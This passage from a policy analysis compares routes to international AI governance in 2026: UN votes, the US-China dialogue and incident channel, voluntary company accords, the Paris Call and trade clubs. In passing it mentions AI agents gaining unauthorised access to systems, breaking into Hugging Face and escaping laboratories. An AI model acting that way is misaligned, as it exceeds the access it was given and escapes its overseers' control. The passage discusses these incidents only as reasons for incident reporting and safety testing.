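The last draft differed from the earlier ones in both its sponsors and its contents, so these figures don't show that support for AI governance had collapsed. Russia introduced it, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors. It affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, called for wider access for developing countries, and warned against a few companies or states monopolising the technology. Brazil, China and India voted for it.

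Many of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence another UN digital process before governments had properly discussed the issues. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States made the more substantive objection that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

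Norway, which had launched the Call for Control two months earlier, voted against the Russian draft. Russia did not sign the Call at its launch, and its UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI. We therefore can't tell from the vote which governments take AI safety seriously.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said instead that Western states were using tricks to delay important decisions, and the Russian reports describe technology sharing and monopoly as the main points of dispute. He may be partly right, since governments don't always give their real reasons. But most of the Western states had supported the Panel in February, and the founding resolution they accepted in 2025 already covered open-source models and computing power for developing countries. These states seem willing to discuss access but not to let Russia write the terms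 before the review.

Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Its reason deserves more attention than it got, because if these countries can't afford to attend, the UN loses its main advantage over smaller groups of rich states.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Since the same countries vote there, the draft will probably pass unless some of them change their votes.

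### A new Secretary-General

Guterres, who has driven much of this work, leaves office at the end of December 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical, partly because several of his initiatives are only a few months old. The Secretary-General recommends the Panel's members, raises money and decides which subjects get a summit, but can't order governments to do anything.

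The process for selecting the Secretary-General favours cautious candidates. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation. Given what Kratsios told the Council, the United States seems likely to object to a candidate who promised a powerful AI regulator.

### Is this route worth taking?

The best argument for the UN is that countries are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. A club of rich democracies might agree on rules sooner, but many governments would see its standards as a way to protect its members' companies. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and the governments that host them. In her view, the UN can at least make sure that everyone else has some say in that development.

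The obvious weakness of this route is that it is slow. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that the next chance to give them more power is in 2027 or 2028. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. If governments decided on an AI institution at the end of 2027 and worked as fast, it would open in the middle of 2031. That might be soon enough for people who expect superintelligence in the 2040s. People who expect it before 2030 would need another way to limit development, unless a crisis made governments move much faster, as Chernobyl did.

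Members don't have to wait for the review, because any of them can propose a resolution at any time. A majority can adopt a treaty over the objections of the most powerful states. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A majority treaty against superintelligence could make building it less respectable and give governments grounds to protest, but judging by that precedent, it would not stop anyone determined to build it.

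Oweke thinks any UN role beyond hosting discussions depends on winning over the American government, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". This is a strong reason not to rely on the UN for a halt, or for inspections of American and Chinese data centres. It matters less for more modest kinds of cooperation. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN concentrate on problems that national governments can't handle alone, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Victims and willing companies could report incidents to a shared register even if the American government stayed out, though the register would have gaps without a legal duty to report.

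## Routes through the United States and China or through coalitions of states

The UN can't bind the United States or China against their will. One alternative is to start with those two countries, which host most of the leading AI developers, and let other states join any agreement they reach. Another is for a coalition of states to set rules first and use their markets to bring in the rest.

A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI at once, and two governments can agree on a text faster than the 193 members of the United Nations can. But either government can stop the deal by losing interest, and other countries have to live with terms they didn't negotiate.

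### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The United States issued no similar statement at the time, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, the South China Morning Post reported in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

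The second meeting, in Washington in late September, went further. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's one-page account also mentioned both, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

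On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the channel still wasn't operating. Communication depended largely on senior officials contacting one another, sources told Reuters in a report carried in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

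Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both men favoured at least some minimal limits on AI but hadn't discussed what "minimal" meant, 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

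Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the meeting's most specific result, but it isn't in any written statement. China's foreign ministry spoke of human control in general but didn't mention limits on military systems, as the Czech news site Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

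| Meeting | What the United States announced | What China announced |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No dialogue at first | A dialogue on AI, with no date |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | A dialogue in November and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Coordination on safety risks, and human control of AI in general |

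Bessent's words allow two readings of the military understanding. If humans must be involved in "any" decision, someone has to approve each shot an air-defence system fires. But he also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and one general's approval of a whole campaign might satisfy that. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

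Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has to approve 120 targets in an hour has thirty seconds for each, so the human involvement may be only nominal. The narrower 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden covered only nuclear weapons, but its meaning was less open to dispute.

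These arrangements could also disappear quickly. The Biden administration's AI dialogue with China met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then lapsed. The next test of the current dialogue is the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### What an incident channel needs

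Installing a phone line is easy. The harder part is making sure that somebody has something to say on it in time.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, and OpenAI had taken as long to tell Washington as it took to tell Australia, the channel would have been of no use for almost twelve weeks.

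The two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold makes it more likely that the call comes before the damage is obvious, but officials may stop reading the reports if most are trivial.

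A channel with two levels would reduce this trade-off. Technical staff could exchange minor reports every week, while a few kinds of incident would go directly to national leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Australia's experience with OpenAI's unread email supports his view.

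Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that had ordered an attack wouldn't report it. But it might claim that the attack was an accident, so the sender of a warning may have to show logs from the escaped system to be believed. Those logs could reveal how advanced the system is, which is a good reason to agree in advance on what evidence to share. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

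Finally, a crisis hotline works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A duty to respond would help, but such duties can take a long time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

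Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Even if he is right, the channel is worth completing, because it could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agent for an attack, even if it is rarely used.

### Why neither government has offered to slow down

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. In September he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more and saw no reason to open American technology to a rival.

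This position has serious arguments behind it. Equal limits would hold back the leader more than the follower, and if nobody can yet reliably verify the limits, they would bind only the side that obeyed them. Bessent adds that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are using in cyberattacks. The United States can also regulate its own companies without a treaty.

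The US government has so far mostly asked AI companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. They met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for several steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

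These steps address what went wrong in the summer of 2026, and outside auditors might find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But the companies can leave the accord at any time. The accord also sets no date for a duty to report incidents to the government, so it doesn't provide the domestic reporting that the channel with China needs.

Trump's estimate of the American lead also weakens his argument. A country a year ahead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. The argument for haste is stronger if the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025.

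China sounds more cooperative. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that all sides should work together on its development and governance. But China hasn't offered to slow its own developers either, and it has reasons not to. A freeze at today's levels would keep it in second place. On the day Mao spoke, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

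Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said the United States appears to want to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same article calls nuclear arms talks among China, Russia and the United States unfair because China's arsenal is so much smaller. A Chinese negotiator could make a similar objection to equal limits on AI.

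Each government therefore suspects that the other wants cooperation on terms that would help it win the race. Trump announced the joint guardrails and said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. The two can still warn each other about runaway agents or compare tests, since neither would have to give up any capability. But their mutual suspicion makes a bilateral limit on development unlikely unless one of them comes to fear the technology more than it fears the other.

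### How a club gets others to join

States that don't want to wait for the United States and China can form a club, a group that gives its members advantages in return for keeping common rules. *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes one for climate policy. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on everything they import from non-members, to discourage other countries from benefiting from the members' emissions cuts without making their own. Nordhaus found that no coalition with ambitious targets was stable without penalties, but that modest tariffs could keep a large one stable.

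An AI club could put pressure on developers directly. A developer has a financial reason to accept the club's rules if

s × Π > K

where s is the share of its profit that comes from the members' markets, Π is its total yearly profit, and K is the yearly cost of following the rules. Suppose a company makes $40 billion a year. If independent testing costs it $1 billion, a club that accounts for just 2.5% of its profit can make testing worthwhile. If a rule delays its best models everywhere and costs $15 billion, the club would need to account for 37.5%. Market access is therefore a much better lever for testing and incident reporting than for a slowdown.

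The threat to exclude a company also has to be believable. Nordhaus's tariffs do little economic harm to the countries that impose them, and may even benefit them, but blocking a leading AI model would hurt a country's own businesses and hospitals. Exclusion becomes much easier once one leading developer has accepted the rules, because customers can switch to its products. A levy on models that haven't passed the club's tests would be milder than a ban, and governments might be more willing to use it.

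The company's home government may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A club that depends on American chips would have to take such threats seriously.

A club of states can use market access to exert only a little control over open-weight models or systems that aren't for sale. A rule about products would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Conditions on market access can cover such systems only if they apply to how a company develops AI as well as to what it sells, as Australia's planned standards would.

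### The Paris Call

The clearest candidate for an AI club is the declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, after an online meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) speaks of a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe and widely available. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), from Paraguay, describes its commitments:

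- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating models, which will cover misuse and loss of control, and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public database.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a new international mechanism for cooperation.
- Developers will disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts to test their models, and build in ways to shut them down.
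- Governments will give whistleblowers secure channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

Companies signed as well as states, which is unusual. The seven involved included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties, according to *International security of the AI* (2026) from the Lebanese outlet Libnanews.

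Only six states signed at the start: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part but weren't among the signatories listed in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report from the German news agency dpa-AFX. According to the report, the list of participants included no official EU representative.

The EU's absence is a problem for Macron's idea of making market access depend on the Call's principles. EU members have a common trade policy, so France, Finland and the Netherlands can't set their own tariffs. The signatories' market is also small. The six produce roughly 7% of world output, so if the company's $40 billion in profits were spread in proportion to output, it would risk about $2.8 billion by ignoring them. If the rest of the EU, Britain and Japan joined, the group would produce just over a quarter of world output and the company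 would risk about $11 billion, which is still too little to make it accept a delay that would cost it $15 billion.

The Call doesn't ask for such a delay, so a larger version could work. Macron would need to bring in the European Commission and turn the principles into tests that a company can pass or fail. Japan may resist strict uniformity, since its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

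### Other coalitions

| Coalition | Who is in it | What members undertake | What gives it influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Six states at its launch, plus companies and civil society groups | Evaluation, incident reporting, whistleblower channels | Possibly market access, if the EU takes part |
| Pax Silica | The United States and nine partners signed its latest declaration | Protecting AI supply chains, and stopping theft and smuggling | Chips, investment and American favour |
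| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States | Assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | International law, for states that ratify it |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Nothing binding; they run joint tests | Technical expertise |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China invites all countries to join | Cooperation on development and common rules, as China proposed it | Possibly access to Chinese technology and training |

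The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among them. Countries that ratify it must also give people a way to complain if AI violates their rights, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but a signature alone doesn't commit a country to these duties. The convention is mainly about human rights, so it would do more to address a biased welfare algorithm than an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory.

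The institutes' network has no power over anyone, but its work deals more directly with the catastrophic risks. Its founders in November 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have since tested AI agents together in several languages and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call relies on this network for its evaluations. China wasn't a founding member, so one of the two countries that matter most is missing from the technical work as well.

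China has promoted its own AI organisation since July 2025 and has proposed Shanghai as the headquarters. It offers poorer countries shared technology and a say in the rules. The plan doesn't include foreign inspections of Chinese developers.

Pax Silica is an American project to protect the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November the United States signed its San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The chip-equipment maker ASML is based in the Netherlands.

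This gives Pax Silica much more leverage than the Paris Call has, but its members use that leverage for economic security. If the Trump administration supported it, they could decide to supply advanced chips only to developers that accept safety tests, which would bring Pax Silica close to O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Trump has also said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad, which would remove one of the main benefits that partners such as Qatar might hope for.

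### How the routes compare

| | Two powers | A club with market access | The United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if both leaders want it | Months for a declaration, years for enforceable rules | Slow |
| Frontier developers covered | Most | Those that want the members' customers | All in principle, but without enforcement |
| Legitimacy | Low outside the two countries | Higher for members than for outsiders | High |
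| Durability | Depends on two leaders and their relationship | Better once the rules are in members' laws | Good for institutions, weak for commitments |

No coalition can replace a deal between the United States and China in addressing the risk of a race between them. But a coalition may do more than such a deal about incidents like those of 2026, because it can make companies report to the countries they harm.

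That difference is central to the objection from middle powers, which have wealth and influence but few or none of the leading developers. Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. The two powers could also write rules that suit their own companies, or trade AI safety for concessions on something else. Trump and Xi discussed tariffs and Taiwan at the same meeting as AI, and neither Taiwan nor any other middle power took part.

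An agreement between the United States and China that prevented a catastrophe would protect Australians even if Australia had no role in it. But without a role, Australians couldn't check that the agreement was working, and they would have little protection from smaller harms. The two powers could easily meet part of this objection by promising to pass on any warning that concerns a third country.

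Some researchers want middle powers to build up their own AI capabilities instead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025), by Bengio and several European and Canadian institutions, calls on states to pool computing power, data and talent. If these states ever had to block an American or Chinese AI product, they could switch to one from their joint developer. That developer would also be another competitor in the AI race unless its founders held it to stricter rules.

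An agreement between two powers can grow to include many countries. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons joined after winning some concessions, but China and France, which had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. An AI agreement could develop similarly, though other countries could catch up in AI much faster than they could build a nuclear bomb.

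Coalitions can also do preparatory work for the United States and China. If the institutes' network agreed on a standard format for incident reports, the two countries could use it in their channel without having to negotiate their own. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to put AI high on the agenda. Since the United States and China are both members, Britain could use the G20 to ask them to adopt the parts of the Paris Call that require the smallest concessions from them.

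Pax Silica is the coalition most likely to hinder cooperation with China. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Mao said that countries shouldn't form closed, exclusive groups in AI. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but China would have a reason to refuse inspections and build up its own bloc if it saw a safety club as a way to keep it behind. If Pax Silica's members ever attach safety rules to their chips, they could reduce this danger by offering China the same chips on the same terms. The United States has so far shown no willingness to do this.
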